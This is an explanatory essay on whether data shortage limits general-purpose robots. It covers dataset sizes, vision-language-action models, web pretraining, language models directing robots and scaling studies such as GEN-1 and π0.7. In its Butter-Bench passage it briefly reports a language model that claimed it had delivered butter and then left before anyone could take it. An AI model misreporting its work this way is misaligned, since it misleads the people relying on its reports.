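Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in the editorial *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a modern vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported by then held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had gathered in less than a year. At that rate, Goldberg wrote, collecting enough data for a general-purpose robot would take 100,000 years.

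At three quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would read about 175 million tokens a year, or 17.5 trillion in 100,000 years. Potter says the largest models now train on tens of trillions of tokens, so Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years is reasonable for them. However, Goldberg also describes the target as a "ChatGPT-sized" dataset. The 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3 would take only about 1,700 years to read, and GPT-3 was already a fairly general model of language. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on which language model a robot is supposed to match.

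The one-year figure is already out of date. Generalist AI trained its GEN-1 policy on half a million hours of real-world data, which is about 57 years of continuous recording. This reduces Goldberg's gap from a factor of 100,000 to about 1,750. Other collections compare as follows.

| Collection | What it contains | Hours | Years of continuous recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, Physical Intelligence's first general policy | Robot data | 10,000 | 1.1 |
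| Ambi Robotics, over four years | Robots sorting packages | 193,000 | 22 |
| GEN-0, GEN-1's predecessor | Real-world manipulation | 270,000 | 31 |
| GEN-1 | Real-world manipulation | 500,000 | 57 |
| NVIDIA's full collection | People working, with hand tracking | 1 million | 114 |
| Maxinsights, the supplier in 凤凰网's article | Mainly first-person video of people | 1.5 million | 171 |
| YouTube, by Goldberg's estimate | Video of every kind | 307 million | 35,000 |
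| Goldberg's target | Equivalent of a vision-language model's data | 877 million | 100,000 |

Not all of these hours include what Goldberg wanted, which was video together with a robot's motor commands. Neither wearable pincers nor film of human hands can record those commands directly. Goldberg also doubted that anyone would soon extract precise three-dimensional movements from ordinary internet video. Since then, CMU Robotics Institute's *VideoManip Converts Videos of People and Objects Interacting Into Training Data* has described a system that can use any video focused on a person handling an object. If such methods became precise enough, YouTube alone would supply a third of Goldberg's total, although much of its video doesn't show anyone handling an object.

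Goldberg's assumption that data would be collected at a constant rate has held up worst. If the largest dataset started at 57 years of data and doubled annually, it would reach 100,000 years of data in about eleven years. The cost might slow this growth but doesn't rule it out. At the prices quoted in EconoTimes, recording and preparing 100,000 years of first-person video would cost about 530 to 700 billion yuan, or roughly $75 billion to $100 billion.

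Generalist AI went further in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, where a heading says that robotics is no longer limited by data. The company had 270,000 hours of data at the time, but it went on to collect nearly twice as much. When it introduced GEN-1, it said that the policy did not solve all tasks and that more physical experience should bring further abilities.

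### Is an hour of movement worth an hour of reading?

The comparison in years treats an hour of reading and an hour of movement as equally informative. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, an essay that reworks Goldberg's estimate, compares useful tokens instead. It counts one per camera frame, at ten frames a second, because successive frames contain mostly the same information, and assumes that a robot supplies useful data only about a tenth of the time. That gives 3,600 useful tokens an hour, against about 20,000 for the reader above.

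The essay estimates how long robots would take to produce two trillion tokens, the amount used to train the language model Llama 2. A single robot would need about 63,000 years, which the essay rounds up to 70,000. It then divides by 1,000 for a fleet of 1,000 robots, by ten for simulation and by ten again for human video, which gives 0.7 years. The fleet shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the amount of robot data needed. The other two factors assume that simulation and human video each replace a separate part of that data. The essay notes that this assumption might fail if the hard part of robotics is the contact between a gripper and its surroundings. It also notes that a camera image contains hundreds of tokens. If most of them were useful after all, a single robot would need a few hundred years instead of 70,000.

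Practitioners at a discussion reported in 虎嗅网's *具身智能数据竞争转向效率* (2026) were sceptical of such conversions. Peng Pai, a co-founder of a Chinese robotics company, said that nobody could yet verify estimates of how many hours of data robots need, partly because many of the estimates just convert a language model's tokens into hours. Peng said that a robot might learn almost nothing from driving 100 kilometres along an empty road, while a single plastic bag at a busy market could reveal that its cameras and laser sensor give conflicting readings of soft obstacles. The example illustrates the distinction made earlier between shortages of quantity and shortages of coverage.

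The obvious objection to a requirement of 100,000 years of data is that people learn to handle objects with far less. A 20-year-old who has slept eight hours a night has been awake for about 117,000 hours, or 13 years, and has spent only part of that time handling objects. GEN-1 learned from more than four times as many hours, yet no robot approaches the general dexterity of a 20-year-old. This favours the view that algorithms are the bottleneck.

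Hours of human experience are richer, though, because people feel what they touch, choose what to try next and see what their actions do. Physical Intelligence also attributes human dexterity to evolution, which prepared the mind much more thoroughly for physical problems than for calculus. Yudkowsky estimates that the genome is far too small to store many recordings of movement, but it could still specify useful reflexes and a good way of learning from practice. If that is the human advantage, much of it comes from the learning algorithm and the body.

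### Will data solve robotics?

Goldberg moderated a debate on this question at a robotics conference in Atlanta in May 2025. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published the debate in *Science Robotics* as *Data will solve robotics and automation*. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* summarises the arguments.

Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) argued for training robots on data. Rus said that equations work well only in controlled settings, and that no one can write down the physics of folding laundry from first principles. Her laboratory therefore records people cooking, including their gaze and fingertip pressure. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As the team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from its mistakes in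 ways that engineers had previously programmed by hand.

Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL and Frank Park of Seoul National University defended mathematical models. Kaelbling warned that without them a system may work and then suddenly fail, which is unacceptable where people could get hurt. Billard said that robotics differs from language and vision because real-world data is scarce, simulation is limited and physical tasks vary endlessly. Park thought that principles of motion and force could guide which data to collect. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech argued for combining such models with learning from data. He said that robots trained only on raw data had struggled with unusual cases that a physics-based model could anticipate. Tedrake also expected robotics to need both.

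Tedrake's example is good evidence that data can replace some hand-written rules, but it doesn't show that data alone will make robots reliable enough for a home. The opposing side doesn't deny that robots need knowledge. An equation of motion is itself knowledge in a very compact form, and when an engineer builds it into a robot, the robot doesn't have to learn it from examples. So the debate was mostly about how to supply knowledge, and much less about whether a better general learner could do without it.

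Goldberg also proposes combining the two. Goldberg accepts that policies trained on data will eventually win, but doubts that the public and investors will wait, and so wants companies to use conventional engineering to get robots working now and collect data as they work. Such engineering divides a job into parts that people can test and repair separately. One part might calculate the joint angles that position the gripper, while another plans a path that avoids collisions and a learned component chooses where to grasp. The data collected then improves the robot and helps it learn related skills, so that it can do more work and collect more data.

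Goldberg offers Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, as an example. Its robots sort packages on their own but drop one a few times an hour, and people help when needed. Over four years, the robots sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years' worth of data. The company also used this data to teach them to stack packages, which is a rather different skill. The robotaxi company Waymo similarly has remote staff who guide a car when it meets something unfamiliar.

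Other companies have less use for hand-built parts. A business that packs online orders, quoted by Physical Intelligence, says traditional automation couldn't handle its variety of items and soft packaging, and that vision-language-action models improve with more data instead of more engineering hours. Both approaches need robots that are useful enough to stay at work, but Goldberg's also limits what the data covers, because a company has to find a profitable job for a robot before it can record the robot doing it. Package sorting can supply a lot of data about packages, but none about dishwashers or shoelaces. Progress from one skill to the next can also be slow. Holson pointed out that Waymo was driving on roads in 2009 but that Holson couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

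## How much does language and image pretraining help a robot?

Robot recordings are slow to collect, so engineers have tried to use knowledge from fields where data is plentiful. A vision-language model has learned from web images and text what a strawberry looks like and that dirty plates go in the sink. If skills transfer easily between fields, a policy built on such a model should need much less robot data than one trained from scratch.

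### From camera image to movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) receives one or more camera images and an instruction, such as "put the plate in the sink". The network's image encoder turns small patches of each image into lists of numbers, and the words of the instruction are also converted into lists of numbers. A transformer then processes them all together. An ordinary vision-language model outputs text, but a VLA has to output movements for the robot.

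The simplest solution is to write the movements as text. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) did this at Google DeepMind in *RT-2*. Each action specified how far to move the robot's hand in three directions, how far to rotate it about three axes, how far to open the gripper and whether to stop. They divided the range of each movement into 256 equal steps, so an action became a short string of whole numbers. The model learned to predict these numbers from an image and an instruction, just as it had learned to predict words. After the robot made each movement, the camera took another picture and the model predicted the next action.

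This needs no new parameters, but 256 steps are coarse for delicate work, and producing the numbers one at a time is slow. Physical Intelligence's π series therefore adds a second, smaller network called the action expert. In *π0.5* (2025), the model is given an instruction such as "clean the bedroom" and first writes a smaller step, such as "pick up the pillow". The action expert, which has 300 million parameters, then uses the base model's internal representation of the scene to generate 50 successive joint commands, enough for one second of movement.

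The action expert learns by flow matching, a method that turns random numbers into movements. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, give the formula for its training examples:

a_τ = τ·a + (1 − τ)·ω

Here a is a recorded movement, ω is random noise and τ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mixture. If the recorded joint angle is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and τ is 0.25, the network receives −0.1 and learns to predict ω − a, the difference between the noise and the recording, which is −1.2. Subtracting it from the noise gives back the recorded angle. When the robot is working there is no recording, so the action expert starts from pure noise, predicts the difference, removes a fraction of it and repeats this a few times. Different noise can lead to different movements, which is useful when a task can be done well in several ways.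 For example, if half the demonstrators went round a cup on the left and half on the right, a network that learned the average of their movements would knock the cup over.

### How robot training can damage a model's knowledge

The action expert starts with random parameters, so it makes large errors, and ordinary training corrects them by adjusting the base model's parameters as well. Many of these early adjustments change a base model that already worked well, and they can degrade what it learned about objects and language. In an example from Driess and colleagues, a robot running the policy π0 was told to put a spoon in a bin but picked up a piece of rubbish instead.

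Driess and colleagues froze the base model's parameters to protect its knowledge, but the policy scored zero because a model that has never trained on robot data does not represent a scene in enough detail to guide movement.

Knowledge insulation lets the action expert use the base model's representations but stops the action expert's training from changing the base model. The base model instead learns about movement by predicting the same recorded actions as tokens, a format close to the one it was trained on. It also keeps training on captions and questions about images. After training, the robot gets its movements from the action expert alone, which avoids the slow process of generating tokens.

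With this method, the policy learned to clear a table in far fewer training steps. π0 needed 7.5 times as many to reach a similar score. The new policy also followed instructions better, although just mixing web data into the training achieved much of the same effect. On a separate set of tabletop tasks, the new method scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, with a margin of 0.09 either way, so the difference could be chance. Robots still ignored some instructions. Driess and colleagues think this is because the task is often obvious from the scenes in the training data, so the policy can do it without attending to the words.

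The faster learning came largely from a better training method, which fits the view that algorithms are the bottleneck. However, the method also preserves knowledge from pretraining, and the comparison measured only training steps, so it does not show how much robot data the method saved.

### Help with meaning and help with movement

RT-2 provided early evidence of what a robot gains from web data. Its robot data came from 13 robots that Google had operated for 17 months in an office kitchen. Brohan and colleagues compared RT-2 with RT-1, an earlier policy that learned from the same robot data but was not built on a vision-language model. Physical Intelligence later trained π0.5 with and without web data. The table gives success rates in per cent.

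| Test | Less web knowledge | More web knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1 and RT-2: tasks in the robot data | 92 | 91 to 93 |
| RT-1 and RT-2: unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and places | 32 | 62 |
| RT-1 and RT-2: commands involving symbols, reasoning or recognising people | 17 | 40 to 60 |
| π0.5: conditions similar to training | 82 | 83 |
| π0.5: unfamiliar objects | 74 | 94 |

Pretraining on web text and images made almost no difference in familiar conditions but helped a lot when the robot had to recognise something new. The larger version of RT-2 succeeded in 58 per cent of tests that involved matching colours or following instructions in languages such as Spanish and German, without anyone having to record a robot demonstration for each new word.

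RT-2 was also far bigger than RT-1, with up to 55 billion parameters against 35 million. To separate the effect of size from that of pretraining, Brohan and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter version on robot data alone. It succeeded in 9 per cent of the unfamiliar situations, compared with 42 per cent for the same network after pretraining. Size alone clearly doesn't explain the improvement. But RT-1 succeeded in 32 per cent, so the 9 per cent probably reflects how badly a very large network learns from a small dataset. The benefit of pretraining looks smaller against RT-1, which is the fairer comparison.

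The π0.5 comparison may instead understate the value of pretraining, because Physical Intelligence removed web data only from the robot's later training. The policy still started from a base model that had learned from the web, so the 20-point difference measures what it gained from continuing to see web data. Still, other robot data mattered more. Success with unfamiliar objects fell to 31 per cent without recordings from stationary robots in many other homes, and to 49 per cent without the older collection from other types of robot. Removing either collection also hurt performance in familiar conditions, where web data had made no difference.

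Web knowledge did not give RT-2 new movements. The robot did badly at grasping objects by the handle, wiping with a towel and folding. In one tabletop test it moved to the correct object, a pen, but the pen rolled off the table when the robot pushed it. In another it pushed a banana too far from its centre of mass. The policy could identify both objects but couldn't predict how they would move. Brohan and colleagues attributed the lack of new movements to the limited variety of skills in the robot data. In the Robot Olympics, an ordinary vision-language model fine-tuned without earlier robot training completed none of the tasks, which is consistent with their explanation.

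Language can still help with an unfamiliar task by breaking it into steps the robot can already do. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes a test in which the newer π0.7 had to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. It failed on its own but succeeded when a person talked it through the task. Engineers can use such coaching to train the part of the model that chooses the steps, without recording more remote-controlled movements. But the training data already contained two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer and others of an arm opening one and putting a bottle inside. The coaching seems mainly to have helped the robot select and order movements similar to those in its training data.

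### Does a better base model make a better policy?

If general ability carries over to movement, a robot policy should perform better when built on a stronger base model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VLM4VLA* with nine vision-language models of 1.7 to 31 billion parameters. They turned each into a policy in the same way, adding less than 1 per cent new parameters, and trained it on the same robot data. The policies received a single camera image and no information about joint positions. All the tests were in simulators.

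Pretraining itself helped a great deal. On Calvin, a benchmark in which a robot attempts five tasks in a row, one model completed 3.9 tasks on average with pretraining and 1.4 when trained from random parameters. On SimplerEnv, whose tasks include picking up a carrot and stacking a cube, the same model succeeded 48 per cent of the time with pretraining and 16 per cent without. Two other models showed similar drops. As with RT-2, part of the gap may come from the difficulty of training billions of parameters from scratch on limited data.

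A stronger base model helped much less reliably. Zhang and colleagues compared each model's general ability, estimated from tests such as answering questions about images, with the success of the resulting policy. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together perfectly, and 0 that they have no linear relation. The correlation was 0.84 on Calvin but −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on Libero, a third benchmark. Of the nine models, the smallest, Kosmos-2, scored highest on SimplerEnv, at 60 per cent, and the largest scored lowest, at 45 per cent.

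With only nine models, the two negative correlations are too weak to show that better models make worse policies. The ability scores were also approximate, because the models had not all taken the same tests. Each policy's SimplerEnv score came from only 96 attempts, so differences of a few points mean little. The results are still evidence against a strong, general link between how well a model answers questions and how well it controls an arm.

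Even extra training on questions about robots failed to help, and all seven kinds that Zhang and colleagues tested left the policy slightly worse. They trained the base model further on skills such as pointing at objects, judging distances and predicting whether a robot would succeed, and also tried a model that other developers had trained in a similar way. One kind of training improved a model's score on that training's own questions by 60 per cent, but the policy built on the model completed an average of 3.76 Calvin tasks, down from 3.86.

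Further tests pointed to the image encoder as the main obstacle. When Zhang and colleagues froze it during robot training, one policy fell from 3.9 to 2.9 tasks on the Calvin benchmark and another from 3.5 to 0.5. Freezing the numbers that represent individual words made little difference, but the rest of the language model could still change, so this is weak evidence about language as a whole.

An encoder trained on ordinary photographs might cope badly with a simulator's artificial images. To check, Zhang and colleagues first trained a base model to predict recorded robot actions from real photographs, then built a policy on it with the encoder frozen. Success on SimplerEnv rose from 28 to 46 per cent when the encoder could change during the first stage, but barely changed when it was frozen in both. So part of the problem was that the encoder did not represent what control requires. An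 encoder can tell a spoon from a fork and still discard the exact angle of the handle. The gain shrank to three points when the encoder could also adapt during policy training. It also came from robot recordings, so the experiment doesn't offer a way to fill this gap in web pretraining without robot data.

### Can language models direct robots themselves?

A general language model can also use a robot as a tool, without becoming part of the robot's policy. It might plan the steps and leave the movements to a smaller policy, write a program that controls the motors, or issue each movement command itself. Planning failures are especially informative because a shortage of movement data can't easily explain them.

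*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested planning with a wheeled robot that had no arms. The robot's own software handled steering and obstacle avoidance, while the language model looked at photographs and a map, sent messages and chose where to go. The tasks all related to delivering butter in an office, and included finding the bag most likely to contain butter and noticing that the recipient had moved. Each model attempted six tasks five times each. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 40 per cent of the time, while three people using the same tools averaged 95 per cent.

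The failures had little to do with dexterity. Models often chose destinations in a straight line to the target, regardless of walls. None detected that the recipient was missing. One reported that it had delivered the butter and left for its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken it. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained to reason about the physical world, succeeded in 8 of 30 trials (27 per cent), against 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a difference that could be chance. The specialised training brought no visible benefit here, though the robotics model may have been built on a smaller version of Gemini.

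Those models date from 2025, and language models have since improved most at the parts of robotics that resemble programming. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, tried to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The four with access to Claude, Anthropic's language model, took about half as long as the others. Claude could not yet do the job alone, because it could not work out how to connect to the robot.

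In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone. It took under ten minutes on average to finish the four tasks that both teams had completed, while the team with Claude had needed three hours and the other team six. These tasks included connecting to the camera and laser sensor and writing a program to steer the robot. Ilie and colleagues attribute the improvement to general scaling, without any special effort to make the models better at robotics. This is clear transfer, but from programming to other programming tasks. Claude could position the robot dog behind the ball, but it couldn't write a program that nudged the ball back with enough control. The human teams had also failed to write one, though they could do the task by controlling the robot manually after some practice. A researcher with more robotics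 experience wrote a working program.

In July 2026, Berman and colleagues compared several ways of connecting twelve general models to robots, mostly in simulation. The best models wrote controller code that kept a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, but none got a humanoid to stand up from the floor. These tests favoured the models because the simulator paused while each one generated its next command.

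With a robot arm, the models rarely completed a task when they issued every movement themselves. Berman and colleagues added a cursor that a model could move over the gripper camera's image to learn what object was under it and how far away that object was. With the cursor, Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten kitchen tasks rose from 6 to 32 per cent. The model had received no new training in movement, so much of its earlier difficulty must have been in working out where things were. Similarly, telling the models which way a walking robot faced helped them more than showing them extra views of the scene.

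Berman and colleagues also let the language models supervise MolmoAct, a VLA that proposed each movement of the arm. The language model could accept, change or replace each proposal. On familiar tasks, every language model did worse as a supervisor than MolmoAct did alone. Mythos Preview did worse partly because it overruled good proposals. On three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do at all, the strongest language models had some successes. General reasoning therefore helped mainly on tasks that MolmoAct's training hadn't prepared it for.

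There was also some evidence of learning from few examples. When the models had to plan a whole walk in advance from a map, Mythos Preview did well on a short L-shaped route after one practice example, but it failed every time on a longer course, even after 20 practice runs. It succeeded on the short route by learning a particular sequence of commands rather than a general navigation skill.

### Why do new language models rarely improve robots?

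Language models improved greatly between 2023 and 2026. Amelia Michael writes in the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) that new releases have had no comparable effect on robots. Robotics companies mostly train their own models on their own data, and the vision-language models inside those models are usually small and openly available. π0 used one with 3 billion parameters, and Helix, from the humanoid company Figure, uses one with 7 billion. π0.7 still uses one with only 4 billion, The Decoder reports. Michael thinks these vision-language models already parse commands and identify objects well enough that a better one adds little to the control of movement.

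One possible explanation is that text and images contain little motor knowledge. A recipe can describe how smooth the dough should be, but neither it nor a photograph of someone kneading shows how hard to press at each moment. If so, a language model could become much better at mathematics and programming without learning anything about how hard to press. RT-2's failures with towels and rolling pens fit this explanation, as does the weak link between question answering and control in two of Zhang and colleagues' three benchmarks. Generalist AI has moved furthest from language and image pretraining by training GEN-1.5 from scratch on physical data.

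The other reading is that robot builders use small, old models and have not tested strong ones. A company might avoid a large model only because it responds too slowly. Sharrock and colleagues agree that speed is one reason for choosing small models, but they also infer that reasoning does not yet limit demonstrations such as unloading a dishwasher. They think the policy that carries out the movements is the weaker part, and that planning will matter more as that policy improves.

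The evidence on whether larger models do better is mixed. Increasing RT-2 from 5 to 55 billion parameters, with web data mixed into training throughout, raised its success in unfamiliar situations from 44 to 63 per cent. Zhang and colleagues found no such improvement with size on SimplerEnv or Libero. Differences between the tests may explain much of the disagreement. RT-2 faced new objects, backgrounds and rooms, where a better grasp of meaning should help, while SimplerEnv repeated four simple tasks and depended more on accurate movement. If so, a stronger base model would help a robot decide what to do in a new kitchen, but would not help it much with opening a stiff drawer.

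Both readings could be partly right. Michael suggests that coding agents' failure to speed up robotics dramatically may be a sign that progress needs more real-world data, though she expects that sufficiently capable future models might overcome this. None of the experiments so far combined a leading general model with extensive robot training. Zhang and colleagues trained their models on robot data, but the largest had only 31 billion parameters. Berman and colleagues used some of the strongest models available but did not train them to control a robot.

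A direct test would be to fine-tune a leading model and a small one on the same robot recordings, then measure how many demonstrations each needs to learn an unfamiliar movement. Running the test in a simulator that pauses between commands would keep the larger model's slower responses from affecting the result. If the leading model needed far fewer demonstrations, robot builders would have been failing to use an advantage that already exists. If both needed about the same number, that would be strong evidence that the missing knowledge has to come from physical experience.

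## Does more robot data bring general skill?

If robots lack physical experience, the obvious remedy is to record more of it. The recordings might teach a robot only the tasks they show. In that case, a robot with a thousand hours of shirt folding would need as many demonstrations to learn to seal an envelope as a robot without that experience. Or each new task might need fewer demonstrations as the robot's experience grows. Since 2024, several groups have tried to measure which happens.

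### Variety and repetition

The early measurements covered one task at a time. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers, mostly of pouring water into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. They trained separate policies for each task and tested them on objects or in places the policies had not seen, scoring each attempt from 0 to 1. The average shortfall from a perfect score roughly followed a power law:

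1 − S = c/N^a

S is the score and N is the number of different objects, places or object-place pairs in the training data. The constant c sets the size of the shortfall, and a sets how quickly it shrinks.

Extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. Lin and colleagues used 16 places with four objects in each and varied the total from 64 to 6,400 demonstrations. The score levelled off at about 800 demonstrations, so coverage limited the policies more than quantity did. Fifty demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different object in each, gave about 90 per cent success in new places with new objects. Four people recorded enough demonstrations for two further tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger, in one afternoon.

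That afternoon's work also relied on an image encoder that other researchers had trained on a large collection of pictures. When Lin and colleagues trained the same encoder from scratch, the score for pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03. They predicted that a score of 0.99 for placing the mouse would require 1,191 object-place pairs, about 37 times as many as they had. This prediction is uncertain because they fitted the curve to six points and left out any irreducible error. Since each policy was trained on only one task, the study could not show whether training on pouring helps with folding.

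### What does a robot gain from other tasks?

Toyota's robotics laboratory tested this directly in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025). The team pretrained a policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, which combined in-house recordings of more than 500 tasks with public robot data. They then fine-tuned the policy on individual tasks and compared it with policies trained from scratch on one task each.

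The comparison was unusually careful. The people running the robot did not know which policy was in control, the policies ran in random order, and an image overlaid on the camera view helped them return each object to its starting position. The team ran 1,800 such trials on real robots and many more in simulation.

On new tasks in simulation, the pretrained policy needed less than 30 per cent of the demonstrations to match a policy trained from scratch. On a real robot setting a breakfast table, the pretrained policy got further with 15 per cent of the demonstrations than the single-task policy did with all of them. The single-task policy never completed the whole job. On 16 simulated tasks from the pretraining data, the fine-tuned policy was clearly better than single-task policies on three under normal conditions, but on ten when the team altered the scene.

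The Toyota team then varied the amount of pretraining. They compared no pretraining with pretraining on a quarter, half and all of the in-house tasks, and on the full collection, which included public data. With only 15 per cent of the task data, performance rose at every step. Extra pretraining mattered less when there were plenty of demonstrations of the task itself, much as Hernandez and colleagues had found for Python code. The policy's design stayed the same throughout, so the gains must have come from the added data or from the extra training that usually goes with it.

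However, pretraining on 1,700 hours of data did not produce a generalist. Without fine-tuning, the pretrained policy was no better overall than the single-task policies, even on tasks from its pretraining, and on real robots in normal conditions it was worse. The team later found an error in how it had scaled the pretraining data, which may explain part of this. Even after fine-tuning, the robot never moved from its starting position in 89 of 200 simulated attempts to turn a cup upside down.

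### From GEN-0 to GEN-1

Generalist AI had about 160 times as much data for GEN-0, its policy of November 2025. Generalist AI pretrained versions of it on different amounts of data, fine-tuned them on 16 sets of tasks and measured how badly each predicted the next recorded action. The error followed another power law:

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

D is the number of recorded movement sequences used for pretraining, D_c sets the scale, and α sets how quickly the error falls as D grows. The formula has no term for error that more data can't remove, but some should remain because two people packing the same bag will always move differently. The formula is therefore best treated as a description of the range the company measured.

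Prediction error is also an imperfect guide to what a robot can do. Lin and colleagues found that it often failed to match real performance, so they used testers' scores. Generalist AI therefore also compared its policies in blind trials on real robots. After fine-tuning on 5.6 hours of task data, policies with more pretraining succeeded more often. The best policies, which reached 99 per cent success in some cases, used all the pretraining and more than 550 hours of task data.

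Network size mattered too. A version with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while versions with 6 and 7 billion kept improving with more data. A laboratory that tested only the small network might have concluded that more recordings wouldn't help.

GEN-1 followed in April 2026, with half a million hours of pretraining data. Generalist AI collected all of it from people wearing its recording devices, so none of it came from robots. Fine-tuning then used about one hour of robot data for each task. The table gives success rates in per cent.

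| Task | GEN-0 design without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2 | 50 | 99 |
| Folding boxes | 13 | 81 | 99 |
| Packing phones | 42 | 62 | 99 |
| Average | 19 | 64 | 99 |

The rise from 19 to 64 per cent shows what pretraining contributed, because the two policies were versions of the same model. The rise from 64 to 99 is harder to interpret. The data less than doubled between GEN-0 and GEN-1, but the company also changed its pretraining methods, added reinforcement learning and human guidance, and altered how the model runs on the robot. If robot data followed Hoffmann's exponent of 0.28 for language, the extra hours would have cut the reducible loss by only about 16 per cent, yet the failure rate fell from 36 per cent to 1 per cent. This comparison isn't conclusive, because small improvements in each movement can add up over a long task,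 but better methods probably account for a good deal of the second rise. Generalist AI also acknowledges that GEN-1 did not reach 99 per cent on every task tested.

### Learning from one demonstration

A policy that needs an hour of data for each task is still far from learning like people, who can often copy a simple action after seeing it once. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (2026) reports the first signs of this ability across a range of tasks.

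GEN-1.5 has a memory of the last 30 seconds of camera images and movements, which it uses to predict what the robot should do next. To teach it a task, an engineer inserts a 3 to 12 second recording of one demonstration into this memory. The rest of the memory fills with what the robot is seeing and doing now. GEN-1.5 then carries out the demonstrated task from a new starting position. This is in-context learning, since no parameters change.

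GEN-1.5 succeeded 59 per cent of the time on average across ten tasks, which included opening jars, handling zippers and taking money out of a wallet. With fine-tuning, it reached 83 per cent after ten gradient steps (small adjustments of its parameters) on five minutes of data, or roughly 50 demonstrations. Robot policies have typically needed tens of thousands of steps to learn a task. After a single step on one minute of data, GEN-1.5 succeeded 66.5 per cent of the time on a task held back from training.

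Generalist had not trained GEN-1.5 to learn from demonstrations. The pretraining data consisted of continuous recordings, which did not jump from a finished demonstration to a new scene. One possible explanation for this ability is that physical work is repetitive. The way someone packed the ninth box helps predict how they will pack the tenth, and a policy that has learned to continue such patterns could treat a demonstration as the previous repetition.

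The robot did more than replay the recorded movements. When engineers gave it separate demonstrations of unzipping a pouch and taking money out of it, the robot did both in order, adding movements in between that neither recording contained. For some tasks, a demonstration recorded in a simulator was enough for the robot to handle objects of different sizes in different positions, although the pretraining data included nothing simulated. Sometimes a person could demonstrate a task with bare hands in front of the robot's cameras. In both cases, the policy had to recognise what the demonstration achieved, because the exact images and movements no longer applied.

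### The banana and the dustpan

Another experiment tested whether GEN-1.5 could find a method that nobody had shown it. Engineers fine-tuned it on five minutes of people using a brush to sweep a block into a bowl. When they replaced the brush with a banana, the robot swept with the banana. When they gave it a dustpan, it lifted the block on the dustpan and tipped the block into the bowl.

The robot might have been reproducing something similar from its pretraining data. Generalist looked for such examples with a nearest-neighbour search over 1,891,392 scenes. The search converts text descriptions into lists of numbers, which are similar when the meanings are similar, and finds the scenes whose numbers are closest to the task's. The closest scenes looked little like the task, and the company knew of no recording in which anyone used a dustpan this way.

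The search is useful evidence, but searching by description can miss actions that the description leaves out. A scene labelled "cleaning the workbench" might include several seconds of someone emptying a dustpan. People also normally use dustpans to lift things and tip them out, so ordinary cleaning could have taught the policy most of what it needed. The robot may still have been the first to do this with a block and a bowl, which would be a new combination of familiar actions.

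Generalist also found that ten gradient steps changed the policy's parameters by less than 0.15 per cent. It inferred that fine-tuning mostly rearranges knowledge the policy already has, and compared the process to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". The small change is weak evidence for this, because ten small steps would not move the parameters far whatever the policy was learning. The policy's ability to learn a task in so few steps is much better evidence.

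### Better use of mixed recordings

Physical Intelligence released π0.7 in April 2026, four months before GEN-1.5. The company wanted to train the model on a wide range of recordings, including clumsy demonstrations, failed attempts and the robots' own practice. A policy that imitates all of these equally will learn the bad behavior along with the good.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a solution that gives the policy more information about each recording. People rated the quality of each recording from 1 to 5 and marked the mistakes, and the developers added its length. The training prompt included this information along with the instruction, a description of the current step and sometimes a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. The developers left out parts of the prompt at random so that the policy could also work without them. When they run the robot,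 they prompt it for high speed, top quality and no mistakes.

They tested this by training eight policies to fold T-shirts and shorts. Four learned from the best 30, 50, 80 or 100 per cent of the recordings with the extra information, and four learned from the same recordings without it. The policies with the information kept improving as the developers added worse recordings, while those without it could get worse. Whether more data helped therefore depended on how the policies were trained. But the ratings also provided information that was not in the recordings, so the improvement did not come purely from a better algorithm.

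In a second experiment, Ai and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the data. They trained one policy without the 20 per cent of the robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20 per cent. The first policy did much worse on short tasks it had not practised. This suggests that variety in tasks helps with new tasks, which adds to Lin and colleagues' finding that variety in objects and places helps with a single task.

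### Folding shirts with an unfamiliar robot

π0.7 could also use skills on a robot that had never practised them. Nearly all its data on folding came from small, light arms. The developers asked it to fold shirts with two UR5e arms, which are long, heavy industrial arms with imprecise grippers, and for which they had no folding data.

The robot succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts. People operating the small robot usually tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but on the UR5e the policy gripped it from straight above, which suits those arms better.

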